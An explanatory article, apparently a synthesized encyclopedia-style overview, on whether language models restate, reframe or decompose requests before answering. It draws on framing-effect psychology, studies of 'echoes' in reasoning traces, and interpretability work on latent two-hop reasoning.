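# Reframing and decomposition of requests by language models before answering

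## What does it mean for a model to reframe or decompose a request?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. Before answering a person's request, the model may reword it, treat it as another kind of task, or split it into smaller questions. Psychologists began studying how people do this long before language models existed, partly because two wordings of the same problem can lead people to different answers.

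### From prompt to answer

The text that goes into the model is the prompt. Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta that needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and those numbers pass through a stack of layers that revise them step by step. The numbers at a given layer and a given position in the text are the activations there. In the notation of *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025), the activation at layer l is

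h^l = h^(l−1) + A^l + F^l

where h^(l−1) comes up from the layer below, A^l is the contribution of a component named attention, and F^l is the contribution of a small network that works on each position separately. Attention brings in information from other positions, but only from earlier ones. The activations at the third word of a request therefore cannot reflect anything in the fourth.

After the last layer, the model turns the activations at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. Lincroft and colleagues explain that each run can use only what the model learned in training and the text so far. That text includes anything the model has already written, so it can matter whether the model writes down an intermediate step or goes straight to the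 answer.

Developers train reasoning models to write a long passage of working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a riddle about something "dark as night" that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a trace answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line. A reasoning system quoted each line, noted what it suggested, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean. One riddle is weak evidence, and the trace doesn't lead clearly to the answer, since near the end the system wrote that the pencil and the candle seemed to fit well.

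### One request, three operations

Suppose someone asks: "My train is at 9:40 and the station is a 25-minute walk. When should I leave?"

A restatement is the model's rewording of the request, meant to keep the same meaning. Here the model might write, "The user wants to know what time to leave home for a 9:40 train, given a 25-minute walk."

A reframing is a restatement that changes which aspect of the request stands out, or what kind of task the model takes it to be. Given the same facts about catching a train, "This is a subtraction problem" leads to an answer of 9:15, while "This is a question about how much risk of missing the train to accept" leads to something like 9:05.

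Decomposition splits a request into smaller questions or steps whose answers combine into the final answer. To work out when to leave for a 9:40 train, for example, a person might ask how long the walk is, how long it takes to find the platform, and what 9:40 minus the total is. Decomposition and reframing often occur together. A person who adds the question about the platform has also reframed the request, because they no longer treat it as plain subtraction.

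Restatement and reframing differ by degree. "What is the latest time I can leave?" rules out the cautious answer, even though it sounds like a faithful paraphrase. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for its experiments on mathematics, logic and code problems. A rewrite counts as legal only if it keeps the facts, the constraints, the goal and the set of correct answers, and gives away no part of the solution. The paper's decompositions list subgoals without answering them, and its "typed reformulations" recast a problem as, say, verification or planning. By that standard the switch from subtraction to risk fails, because 9:15 and 9:05 cannot both be the one correct answer. The standard suits test problems, which come with an answer key. Most everyday requests don't have one, which makes it much harder to say whether a rewrite has kept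 the task the same.

### Where it can happen, and what each place allows a researcher to show

A separate program, often another language model, can rewrite the request as a new prompt before the answering model runs, so that the answering model never receives the original. This arrangement is the easiest to test. The researcher gives both versions to the same model under the same instructions, as Zhang and colleagues do, and compares the answers. If the rewrite preserves the task, a reliable difference in accuracy must come from the wording. This test cannot show that the answering model would have rewritten the request on its own.

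The place to look for reframing or decomposition is the model's written reasoning trace. Some traces open with an echo, a passage that repeats or paraphrases the request, and anyone with access to the traces can count how often this occurs. But a sentence in a trace may have had no influence on the answer, and even a fully visible trace can leave out what did. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the computation behind the answer, from monitorability, which is whether a reader of the trace and the output can detect some behaviour of interest, such as an error.

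Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they test it through behaviour. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a predictor sees a model's answer and trace for one input, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly changed input. If the trace describes what mattered to the answer, it should help the predictor. When a model gives its most common answer only 60% of the time, no predictor can beat 60% accuracy on that question. In the train example, suppose the model writes in its trace that the risk of missing the train decided its answer. A researcher could add that another train leaves five minutes later. If the model still recommends exactly the same departure time, the risk probably didn't affect its answer.

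A correct answer does not show that the trace is valid either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, found that right answers often come with invalid working, and more often on harder problems. The study also notes that a model may need its trace to reach the answer even when the derivation written there is wrong.

A model might also split a request into parts, or treat it as a particular kind of task, in its activations without writing about it. Lincroft and colleagues describe two ways to examine these activations. One, the logit lens, converts the activations at an intermediate layer into tokens, as if the model had to output its next token at that point. This shows what information is present at that layer, but later layers may overwrite it, and the model may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens.

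Activation patching changes the model's computation. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which gives "Paris", and on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". The researcher then repeats the Colosseum run with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves to "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. If nothing changes, the relevant information is somewhere else. Researchers usually repeat this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. The method requires access to the model's internals, which in practice mostly means models whose developers have published them. Lincroft and colleagues also found, in a workshop with philosophy graduate students, that the logit lens works best when the prompt has one predictable next token. "When should I leave?" doesn't have one, so the clearest evidence about activations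 tends to come from requests much simpler than the ones people usually make.

### The framing effect

The person asking can also change the wording of a request, as the model or a program working on its behalf does in the cases above. A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by rewording a request without changing the facts or the question.

In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an "unusual Asian disease" expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, while another read the same outcomes described as deaths.

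| Wording | Certain outcome | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do: 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | "400 people will die": 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

Saving 200 out of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400, and the gambles are equivalent too, but the majority preference still reversed. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

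Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life (or dollar) counts for a little less than the one before. Square roots can illustrate this. Saving 200 lives for certain is worth about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or about 8.2, so the certain option wins. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of 20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of two-thirds of 24.5, or about 16.3, so the gamble wins. (The full theory also replaces the stated probabilities with "decision weights", which this sketch leaves out.) If each further life counted the same and people used the stated probabilities, the wording would make no difference.

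Tversky and Kahneman also divide choosing into two phases. People first frame the problem, forming a picture of the options and their possible consequences, and then evaluate what they have framed. That picture depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's own norms and habits. In this theory, any reframing happens in the person answering, between reading the asker's wording and choosing. A language model may not work this way. Its answer might shift with the wording, which is a framing effect, without any step that deserves to be called reframing.

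A study of framing in models also has to distinguish framing effects from prompt sensitivity, a model's general tendency to vary its answers with the wording or format of the prompt. Because almost any rewording will change some answers, *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares framed versions of a scenario with plain paraphrases of it. *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models* reproduced some human framing effects in models and failed to reproduce others.

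### Equivalent puzzles that are not equally hard

Wording also matters in puzzles, which have correct answers, unlike the disease problem. In the 1970s, Hayes and Simon wrote several versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) recounts the results. In one version, three monsters of different sizes pass globes to one another until each holds a globe of its own size. In the other, the monsters keep their globes and change the globes' sizes. The rules correspond exactly, so every position and legal move in one version has a counterpart in the other. People took about twice as long to solve the version with changing sizes. Later work by Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon found pairs of equivalent puzzles that differed in difficulty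 by as much as 16 to 1.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the gap to memory. A player can check whether a globe may move by comparing the sizes of globes already in view, but checking whether a globe may change size means imagining the new size first, which adds one more thing to keep in mind at every step. Planning two moves ahead makes the difference larger. The medium also matters. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could manipulate the harder puzzle directly on a screen solved it in half the time taken by people using pencil and paper.

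These results give a reason to think that rewriting a request could help a model, but they don't establish it. The explanation depends on the limits of human working memory, whereas a language model has the whole prompt available on every run. If rewriting helps models, it may be for a different reason.

### Prediction and explanation

Someone who already knows a model's answer can easily find a reason why the wording changed it, because an explanation only has to fit answers already seen. Predicting the effect requires stating what will happen before seeing the answers, then checking that statement on new cases.

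Zhang and colleagues measured both. They gave eight models 1,064 problems in the original wording and in several rewrites. When they picked, for each problem, whichever version the model had answered correctly, average accuracy rose by 27.6 percentage points. This method, called oracle selection, can't be used on a new problem because it requires knowing which version will succeed. It also benefits from luck, since more attempts give more chances to be right, although extra attempts at the original wording raised accuracy much less. The researchers then derived a rule for choosing rewrites and applied it unchanged to 1,064 other problems. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points on the problems selected for rewriting under that rule. Only this second figure indicates what a user could expect. The two figures cover different sets of problems, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of the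 benefit of hindsight.

Predictions also differ in how specific they are. Tversky and Kahneman offered one group a certain $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and 78% took the certain money. Another group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, which are the first group's odds divided by four, and only 42% preferred the $30 option. Prospect theory predicts the direction of that shift for a group, but not that every individual will reverse. Because different people answered the two versions, the data could not show who would have reversed. The result is also weak evidence of foresight, because the economist Allais had already discovered the pattern. A researcher can give both wordings to the same language model, as many times as needed, and see which answers change. This makes a much stricter test possible, in which someone must name those answers beforehand.

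This raises three questions: whether models reframe or decompose requests, in writing or in their activations; whether doing so changes their answers; and whether anyone can predict the change. A yes to one doesn't settle the next. A model could restate every request in its trace and still give the same answers it would have given otherwise. A change in a request's wording could also reverse the answer without any reframing that a researcher can find.

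## Do models restate the request in their written reasoning, and does it matter?

Reasoning models with readable traces usually begin by restating the request, but it is less clear whether this improves their answers. The most direct experiment found an improvement, but it tested a reminder inserted halfway through the trace rather than a restatement at the start. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems. The experiments on restatement also used models with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while DeepSeek-R1, the model whose traces researchers have described most closely, has 671 billion.

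### How DeepSeek-R1's traces begin

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and let users read its reasoning traces. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, read these traces by hand and found four recurring stages. In the first, problem definition, the model reformulates the problem, typically ending with a sentence such as "I need to find ...". In the second, the "bloom cycle", it splits the problem into subproblems and reaches an interim answer. This stage is usually the longest. In the third, the model reconsiders the interim answer, often several times, and in the fourth it settles on a final answer.

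Marjanović and colleagues annotate an example from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that most of the studies below also use. The problem says that a robe needs 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and asks for the total. The model copies out the question, notes that there are two kinds of fibre, and writes that it needs the total. It calculates 1 bolt of white fibre and adds the two amounts to get 3. It then writes that "half that much" might mean half of something else, goes back to the question and rejects that reading. It raises the same doubt again before answering 3. They call this rumination.

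A harder problem is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. The model first treats the three as a single block and gets 720, which is correct. It then fixes one person's seat and gets 240, and gets 480 in a later attempt. A model can therefore decompose the same request in several ways within one trace, and later decompositions may be worse than the first.

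To apply the four stages more widely, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 400 traces, then inspected its labels. The traces came equally from four tasks: mathematics, questions accompanied by incorrect or distracting information, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests. The problem definition was about the same length in all four, so the habit of defining the problem first isn't confined to mathematics. The tasks differed mainly in how long the reasoning model spent reconsidering. Because GPT-4o was given the definitions of the stages and some hand-labelled examples, its labels show that the scheme can describe these traces, but not that another reader would have arrived at the same stages.

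The orderly opening may also be partly due to how DeepSeek trained the model. The training data included traces that the company had filtered and human annotators had corrected, and Marjanović and colleagues warn that this selection may have shaped the patterns they found. In a preliminary comparison, they found a similar process in Alibaba's Qwen3 models but a very different one in OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has readable traces.

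Other comparisons also suggest caution about generalising from one model. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, collected 24,444 traces from 12 open models. Their method could tell which of two models had written a trace with 80–100% accuracy when the models differed substantially in size, family or specialism. They also found an unusual kind of restatement, in which two Qwen3 models sometimes wrote out the structural formula of a chemical compound from the question to examine its bonds. This is somewhere between a restatement and a reframing, because the compound stays the same but its bonds become much easier to see.

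### Restatement as a category in the activations

Researchers who sort traces by hand may find the stages they expected. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, instead derived their categories from the models' activations. They gave nine reasoning models 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, split the traces into about 430,000 sentences, and averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens.

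They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to reconstruct each average from a short list of learned patterns. The final versions had between 5 and 15 patterns and could use at most three for any one sentence. With so few patterns, each has to capture something that many sentences share. After the training, another language model read the sentences that went with each pattern and gave the pattern a title and a description.

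Two of the nine models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its 14B version, had the title "Problem Restatement". The 8B model in the same series, built on Llama, had "Restating the Question", with the example "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out what happens when an attitude is communicated." The 32B model had "Problem Framing", which also covers recalling background knowledge and breaking the task into sub-questions.

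All four belong to a series that DeepSeek trained to imitate another model's traces. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models were instead trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. The categories for the 1.5B and 7B models in this series include several kinds of planning, but none for restating the question. The 32B model has a "Problem Decomposition" category, whose description includes restating or summarising the problem. Imitation may therefore be one way that models pick up the habit. But each model has only 10 or 15 categories, so a model could often restate the question without restatement getting its own category.

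To test whether the categories were stable, Venhoff and colleagues retrained one autoencoder five times from different random starting points, which reproduced 93.3% of its patterns on average. To test the titles, they had a person title 15 categories without seeing the machine-written titles. The two sets agreed fully on 8 categories, partly on 6, and disagreed on 1. Both tests used Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, so they support the method in general more than the restatement categories.

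### Counting echoes

*Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of restatement in traces. To count these restatements, or echoes, the researchers trained a small neural network to detect them from numerical summaries of the question's meaning and of the first 32 words of the trace. GPT-4.1 labeled the training examples by marking where a trace repeated the meaning of the question. The researchers reviewed 200 of these examples by hand and agreed with more than 96% of the labels. The detector was right on 91.2% of the examples held back from training.

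The detector found echoes in 71–86% of GSM8K traces from three open reasoning models. Its error rate of about 9% could shift those figures by several points, but if it works as well on GSM8K as on its test examples, most traces open with an echo. A detected echo may still be inaccurate, because a paraphrase that subtly changed the task could look like a repetition of the question. A later section covers restatements that get the problem wrong.

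Hao and colleagues then examined one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 1,319 GSM8K problems. The 985 traces with an echo led to a correct answer 63.8% of the time, and the 334 without one 57.2%. The 6.6-point difference is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, though it could be. More importantly, the researchers did not match the two groups for difficulty. If the model tends to echo short or familiar problems, it would do better on them even without the echo.

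### The Echo Likelihood Gap

Researchers can use a model's token probabilities to ask how likely it finds a trace with its echo and without it. Hao and colleagues first define the average log-likelihood of a trace:

L(y) = (1/|y|) × Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the question, y is the trace, |y| is the number of tokens in it, and π is the probability the model gives to token y_t after the question and all the earlier tokens. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a value closer to zero means that the model found the text easier to predict. The Echo Likelihood Gap compares the full trace with the same trace after the echo has gone:

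ΔL = L(full trace) − L(trimmed trace)

Suppose a trace has two echo tokens followed by two reasoning tokens. The model gives each echo token a probability of 0.9, because copying is easy, and each reasoning token 0.5. The natural logarithms are −0.105 and −0.693, so the full trace averages −0.399 per token. Without the echo, the model gives the same reasoning tokens only 0.25 each, so the trimmed trace averages −1.386, which is 0.987 lower.

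Now suppose the echo doesn't affect the reasoning, so the reasoning tokens have a probability of 0.25 with or without it. The full trace averages −0.746 and the gap is still 0.640, because the easily predicted echo raises the average. A positive gap therefore doesn't show that the echo helped the reasoning.

For this reason, Hao and colleagues also calculate a "suffix-only" gap, which compares the probability of the later reasoning alone with and without the echo before it. In the first invented example this is 0.693, and in the second it is zero. Their actual results were:

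| | Correct answers (819) | Wrong answers (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Echo Likelihood Gap | 2.523 | 2.442 |
| Suffix-only gap | 1.145 | 1.294 |
| Remainder | 1.378 | 1.148 |

The last row is calculated by subtraction and reflects how much easier the opening is to predict than the text after it, weighted by the opening's length.

Hao and colleagues emphasise that the full gap is larger for correct answers. In a regression that also included echo length, each extra unit of the gap multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.27. But the gap differs by only 0.081 units between correct and wrong answers, which multiplies the odds by about 1.02. This entire difference also comes from the remainder, meaning that the openings of correct traces were easier to predict relative to the text after them. If the echo helped mainly by guiding the later reasoning, one would expect the suffix-only gap to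 be larger for correct answers, but it is larger for wrong ones.

This awkward result makes more sense given that the suffix-only gap measures how well the later text fits the opening, and a wrong argument can fit its opening very well. If the model opened the robe problem by writing "twice that much white fibre", the line "so white is 4 bolts" would become much more probable but would still be wrong. Hao and colleagues compare the effect to confirmation bias and suggest that the echo may strengthen the model's confidence in coherent but mistaken reasoning. Their data don't show how often this happens. Ordinary references back to the opening would also make the later text harder to predict with the opening removed.

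Another problem is that the passages the researchers removed may contain a good deal of reasoning as well as the echo. They averaged 219 tokens, whereas the robe question has 22 words. In the training data that Hao and colleagues built for a later experiment, traces with an echo were only about 39 tokens longer than traces without one.

The averages also conflict with the paper's definition, under which a trace with no detected echo should have a gap of exactly zero. About a quarter of the 1,319 traces had no detected echo. With that many zeros, the gaps for correct answers would need a standard deviation of at least 1.39, but the reported figure is 0.78. The calculation must have removed an opening from at least some of the traces with no detected echo, so these likelihood figures are weak evidence about echoes in particular.

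### Where the model attends

Hao and colleagues propose that an echo works by refocusing the model's attention. The model repeats the important facts near the start of its trace, so later steps can draw on that copy as well as the original.

They tested this by measuring attention from a trace's tokens to the question and to the opening of the trace. They report the largest differences between correct and wrong traces in layers 7 to 18 of the model's 32, where attention to the opening averaged 14.45% in correct traces and 11.58% in wrong ones. Attention to the question differed much less, at 12.17% and 11.51%. In one correct solution to a problem about a woman selling eggs, the attention within the echo fell mostly on the quantities and words that mattered, such as "16" and "eggs".

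The link with correct answers is fairly strong, and it remained when the researchers measured a fixed 32, 64 or 128 tokens instead of the estimated echo. The difference was about the same size in the early layers (0.820 standard deviations), middle layers (0.832) and late layers (0.828), so the link is not specific to the middle layers.

Nor is it specific to echoes. Hao and colleagues also give the attention to the opening in the last layer, separately for traces with and without an echo:

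| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | 13.74% | 10.46% |
| No echo | 13.28% | 9.87% |

Correct traces attended to their openings about 3.3 percentage points more than incorrect ones did, whether or not the opening echoed the question. Echoing was associated with a difference of only about half a point. On these figures, attention to the opening is a sign of a successful trace, even when the opening doesn't restate the question.

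*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in correct solutions, attention from the final answer's tokens moved forward through the trace while returning to passages such as problem constraints, plans and conclusions. Three annotators found this pattern in 48 of 50 correct GSM8K solutions and 4 of 50 incorrect ones. Restated constraints may therefore be among the passages a model uses when it writes its answer. But this too is a correlation, and a model that has found a coherent solution may simply have a more coherent trace to draw on.

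### Putting an echo back

To test whether an echo causes better answers, researchers have to add or remove one and keep everything else the same. Hao and colleagues started from GSM8K problems that a model had answered wrongly in a trace without an echo. They cut each trace to half its length and had the model continue from there, with and without the inserted words "now I need to look back at the question again:". The problem, the first half of the trace, the settings and the random seed were the same in both conditions.

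| Share answered correctly | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing directly | 15.85% | 21.34% | 10.56% |
| After the inserted phrase | 26.22% | 29.27% | 10.56% |

The two reasoning models gained 10.4 and 7.9 percentage points. The base model, which was trained to continue text but had no reasoning training, gained nothing. Because the researchers changed only the phrase, the reasoning models' improvement is much better evidence of cause than any of the correlations above. These gains are on problems the models had already failed, so the effect on overall accuracy would be smaller. The reasoning models' percentages are consistent with a sample of 164 traces each, which would make the gains 17 and 13 problems.

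The experiment doesn't show which part of the phrase mattered. Hao and colleagues call it echo reinsertion, but the phrase contains none of the question and comes in the middle of the trace. It prompts the model to look again. They report that the models then returned to the original quantities and constraints, while the unprompted continuations followed the reasoning that had already gone wrong. But "wait, let me check that" might have worked as well, and the experiment didn't test it.

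Another of their experiments partly addresses this gap. After DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had produced some reasoning, they added a reminder to look back, followed by the full question. This worked better than inserting generic words such as "So" and "Hmm" on two sets of harder mathematics problems, AIME24 and MATH-500, so an interruption alone is probably not enough. But the generic words include no instruction to check anything, and the benefit could therefore come from the reminder, the repeated question, or both.

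Hao and colleagues used training to test echoes at the start of the trace, where models normally produce them. They had a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, write solutions to GSM8K problems, kept the correct ones, and made two versions of each, one with an opening echo and one without. They then trained separate copies of the same starting model on each version.

| Starting model | GSM8K, trained with echo | GSM8K, trained without | MathQA, trained with echo | MathQA, trained without |
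|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 94.2% | 90.8% | 58.8% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 90.3% | 53.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.2% | 80.5% | 34.8% | 31.4% |

Training with echoes scored higher in five of the six comparisons. The exception, a loss of 2.3 points, becomes a gain of 0.2 points when the answers are read more leniently. All three models also did better with echoes on MathQA, a multiple-choice test they had not trained on.

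However, the two kinds of training data differed in more than the short opening. The instruction for adding an echo also required gpt-oss-120B to repeat the question, or key parts of it, several times during the reasoning. The resulting traces averaged 175 tokens, compared with 136 for the versions without an echo. The benefit could come from the opening, the later repetitions or the extra length.

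The gains that Hao and colleagues report on a third test, Hendrycks-MATH, are hard to take at face value. Qwen3-8B scored 0.8% before their training and 6.1% after training with echoes. In the study by Venhoff and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an older model with a sixteenth of the parameters, scored about 29% on problems from the same collection. The two studies used different questions and grading, but a gap that large suggests the scores in the echo experiment depend heavily on whether the model wrote its answer in the expected format.

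### Repeating the prompt

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested whether models do better when they are given the request twice. According to Hao and colleagues, repeating the prompt improved the performance of models that answered without reasoning first, but helped only slightly or not at all when reasoning was on. Leviathan and colleagues also noticed that models trained by reinforcement learning often learn to repeat parts of the user's request.

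Repeating a request could plausibly help because attention reaches only earlier positions, so a model processes the first words of the request without access to the last ones. In a second copy, every word comes after the complete request. A model that restates the request at the start of its trace creates such a copy for itself, which would explain why a second copy in the prompt adds little. But reasoning could also make the extra copy unnecessary in other ways, for instance by giving the model many more chances to attend to the original request.

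This result need not conflict with the base model's failure to gain anything from the inserted phrase. Both cases involve models without reasoning training, but the interventions differ. Repeating the prompt gives the model the words of the request again, whatever it does next. The phrase "look back at the question" helps only if the model does so, and a model without reasoning training may not.

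### Planning and second looks

Restatement may not be the most important thing models do in a trace. *Thought Anchors* (2025), by Bogdan and colleagues, examined what individual steps contribute to the reasoning of a DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model. According to *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, it found that making a plan and re-evaluating earlier steps were critical for solving mathematics problems. Planning is close to decomposition, and the phrase in the echo experiment prompts the model to re-evaluate. The gain of 8 to 10 points could therefore come from re-evaluating at the right time, which the model does by restating the request.

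Venhoff and colleagues also have some causal evidence about planning. For each category of reasoning sentence, they found a direction in a base model's activations that made the model more likely to write that kind of sentence. They then used a reasoning model to determine when to apply each direction. When the reasoning model was Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the base model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%, although the researchers intervened on only about 12% of the tokens.

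In one solution that the researchers show in detail, "Problem Decomposition" was among the categories applied most often. The choice of category mattered, since the full method closed about 77% of the gap between base and reasoning models across two tests, while applying randomly chosen categories closed only 20–28%. But the researchers did not switch off "Problem Decomposition" alone, so its own contribution is unknown.

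The fact that a behaviour is common says little about whether it helps. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label nine behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 open models, some of which also handled images. For each behaviour they calculated what they call Behavioral Lift:

Lift = P(correct, given the behaviour) − P(correct, given its absence)

The nine behaviours include planning, defined as breaking the problem into explicit sub-steps, but not restatement. On MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, reasoning models planned in 87–91% of their traces, and comparable models without reasoning training did so in 84–92%. So models without reasoning training also decompose problems in writing. Reasoning training mainly increased other behaviours, such as correcting an earlier step, considering alternatives and expressing uncertainty.

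Some other behaviours were more closely tied to correct answers. Among models that handle only text, self-correction had a Lift of 12.4 percentage points, considering alternatives had 1.0, and expressing uncertainty had −13.9. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had one of the highest figures for these models, 79.6. That figure is probably inflated, because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labelled the traces, which makes it easy to judge a model's confidence as justified when its answer was right.

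Their check for difficulty is more relevant to the question of echoes. They had Qwen3-4B write eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems and compared traces for the same problem. In the reasoning version of the model, expressing uncertainty made almost no difference (0.6 points), although the pooled figure had been clearly negative. A likely reason is that models express more doubt about problems they would get wrong anyway. Self-correction was associated with a gain of 26.7 points.

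The gap between 63.8% for traces with an echo and 57.2% for traces without one has not been checked in this way. It could disappear or grow once difficulty is held constant. A simple test would be to generate several traces for each question and compare those that open with an echo with those that don't. Most traces have an echo, so each question would need a fair number of traces to produce enough without one.

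### Models with hidden traces

All of this depends on reading the trace. OpenAI did not give access to the traces of o1, its first reasoning model. When a model's trace is hidden, outside researchers can't count echoes or test what happens when they insert or remove one. The echo detector, for example, needs the first 32 words of the trace exactly as the model wrote them.

A summary is a poor substitute for the trace itself, because the summarizer might leave out an opening restatement as redundant or add a sentence such as "The user wants to know ..." that the model never wrote. A restatement in the final answer doesn't help either, because the model writes it after it has finished reasoning.

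Outsiders could still repeat the request in the prompt and see whether accuracy improves. If it doesn't, the model may already be restating the request, or it may not need to. The traces of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss differ, so a hidden trace may not look like the ones researchers can read.

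## Do models break a request into parts without writing them down?

Models split some short requests into steps inside their activations. The clearest evidence comes from factual questions that depend on one unstated intermediate fact. When researchers replaced the model's internal representation of that fact, the answer often changed to match. Researchers disagree about the order of the steps for longer questions, and there is much less evidence about open requests, such as when to leave for a train.

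This latent decomposition leaves no written steps, so researchers choose requests whose intermediate step they already know and look for that step in the model's activations.

### Two-hop questions

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A person would work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother is Lula. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Stevie Wonder is its bridge entity, because he links the two facts without appearing in the question or the answer.

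A model could also get to "Lula" without going through Stevie Wonder. If its training text often mentioned the song and Lula together, the model may have learned to link them directly as a single fact. Researchers can test which route it takes by changing its internal representation of the singer. The answer should change if the model goes through Stevie Wonder and stay the same if it recalls the single fact.

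Yang and colleagues tried a version of this on 45,595 prompts and three Llama 2 models from Meta. They used the logit lens to measure, for example, how strongly the activations at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" pointed to "Stevie". The signal was stronger than for a prompt about another song or another relation about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then altered the activations to strengthen this signal, and in about 60% of cases the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when the prompt named Stevie Wonder.

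Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Two unrelated tests with success rates of 70% and 60% would both succeed about as often, so the average is weak evidence that models use the bridge to reach the answer. The rate was much higher for some types of question, exceeding 80% in up to 23% of the 52 types. Larger models were better at finding the bridge but no better at using it.

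### SOCRATES and the problem of shortcuts

To answer "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" in two steps, a model would first find her birth year, 1984, and then that year's host, the United States. But Johansson is American, so a model that simply associates her with the United States will also answer correctly, without using 1984.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOCRATES, a test designed to exclude questions that models can answer through shortcuts. The researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and kept a question only if its subject and answer never appeared in the same document. They also asked each model the question with the name removed ("the year the person was born") and discarded the case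 if the model still answered correctly.

Their score is the share of two-hop questions a model answers correctly when it knows both of the separate facts. The model has to answer directly, without writing the bridge first. These were the results for the two best models, both from 2024:

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
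| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall figure is low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge. Only 166 have a country as the bridge, and 101 of those ask for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. The success rate above 80% is real, but it comes from a small and rather narrow set of questions.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better when the bridge is a country because training text more often discusses facts about countries together. They also examined the activations of Mistral 7B, a small open model, using a method called Patchscopes. It copies an activation into a different prompt, which is written to get the model to describe what the activation represents. The model named the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

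Scores were about three times as high on similar questions without the filtering. Writing the steps down made an even larger difference, with GPT-4o correctly answering 92.8% of the questions whose facts it knew. It usually failed to combine those facts without writing the steps down.

Yang and colleagues ran a stricter check on OLMo 7B, whose training text is public, so they could confirm that the subject and the answer never appeared together in that text. The model still answered 13 of 110 two-hop questions correctly, usually after it had learned the two separate facts.

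### From "fast" to "Slow"

*Internal Chain-of-Thought* tests whether models split up instructions as well as questions about facts. Each prompt gives five examples of an unexplained rule, such as "good" followed by "Bad", and then a new word, such as "fast". The correct answer is "Slow", the opposite with a capital letter. The examples show only final answers, so the intermediate answer, "slow", never appears in the prompt.

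The three-part study uses four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 15 of these two-step tasks. One task is to pick the last item in a list and give its first letter.

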